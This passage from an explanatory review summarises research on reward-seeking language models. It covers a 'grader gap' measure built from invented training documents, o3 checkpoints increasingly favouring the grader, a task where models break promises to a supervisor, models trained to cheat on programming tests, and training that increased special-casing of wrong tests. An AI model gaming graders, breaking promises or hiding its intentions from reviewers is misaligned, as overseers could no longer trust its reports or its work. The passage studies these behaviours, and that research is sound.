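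Such cases are hard to measure. A model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and if the prompt describes a grader, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training it to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what a grader rewards. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the model could not copy behaviour from them.

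A single belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union law. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature and the other authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

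grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the other authority. The brackets show what each copy believes, and rate_f is how often its output has the feature. If the first copy uses the feature in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a feature that already appears in nearly every program cannot become much more common.

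They used features with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made a program better.

#### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average.

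Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model and not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users was less effective than the other two kinds of training. The trained model did favour users more than the original had. Their explanation is plausible, but the check was meant to rule out the possibility that the method points to the grader whatever the model's loyalty, and the results on these tasks do not fully rule it out. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whether a single model is a reward-seeker.

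#### The o3 training run

The main result comes from comparing four checkpoints of a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps among those three changed little. If later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better, those gaps would probably have grown too.

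The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets. The researchers do not know why it varied.

The promise task also shows that the issue extends beyond coding style to honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The researchers trained some copies of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and trained other copies to believe the reverse.

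| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test with a well-designed grader could have made it look like the better model. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The documents described situations much like these, so the results may not carry over to less familiar ones.

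#### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on one coding feature rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

Cheating differs from reward-seeking, since a model might learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about a grader. The cheating training did not involve the coding feature, so the large rise in gpt-oss-120b suggests that the model had learned something more general than a trick. The much smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's view that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

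### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Rewarding outcomes may strengthen unwanted reasoning even when every rewarded outcome is correct. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce this effect in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack.

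They first collected solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. The model hacked in 28 per cent of its answers. The researchers then kept only honest solutions, by sampling ten answers to each problem, filtering out hacks with a language model as judge and inspecting the results by hand. This left 146 examples, which they used in two ways:

- In *standard training*, the model learned from the honest solutions with the original instruction still in the prompt.
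- In *re-contextualised training*, it learned from the same solutions with the instruction removed.

Standard training made the model hack less, but re-contextualised training made it hack significantly more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. In half of these passages it mentioned the test cases, and in 32 per cent it said it intended to pass them. In one, it noticed a wrong test, considered working around it, and then wrote a correct program. Because the training prompt did not include the instruction, the model learned to reason this way without being told to.

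Among other models trained on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after re-contextualised training than after standard training. This makes it unlikely that the effect depends only on hidden patterns that a model picks up from its own writing.

These results have limited implications for coded rewards. Azarbal and colleagues trained the models to imitate answers chosen by a judge and a person, not by code, and did not use reinforcement learning. They also removed the instruction between collection and training, an artificial step that they say is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They did not train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the written reasoning was responsible.

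The result still complicates the argument by elimination, because the unwanted behavior increased even though the training and test problems were of the same kind and every approved program was honest. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent failed in levels unlike those it had trained on.

As with the pull-request system, whether this failure is inner or outer depends on whether good feedback has to cover the model's reasoning as well as its outputs. If it does, the failure is outer, because the model also learned from reasoning that nobody had checked; otherwise, the failure is inner.

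Requiring good reasons would also help with reward-seekers, which behave well while a grader is running but for the wrong reasons. But a function that checks for contact with a coin, or runs a program on test inputs, cannot detect why the agent acted as it did. Someone would have to read the model's reasoning or train another model to do so, and the reward would then no longer be purely programmatic. Rewarding the model based on its reasoning might also teach it to hide its intentions, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down.
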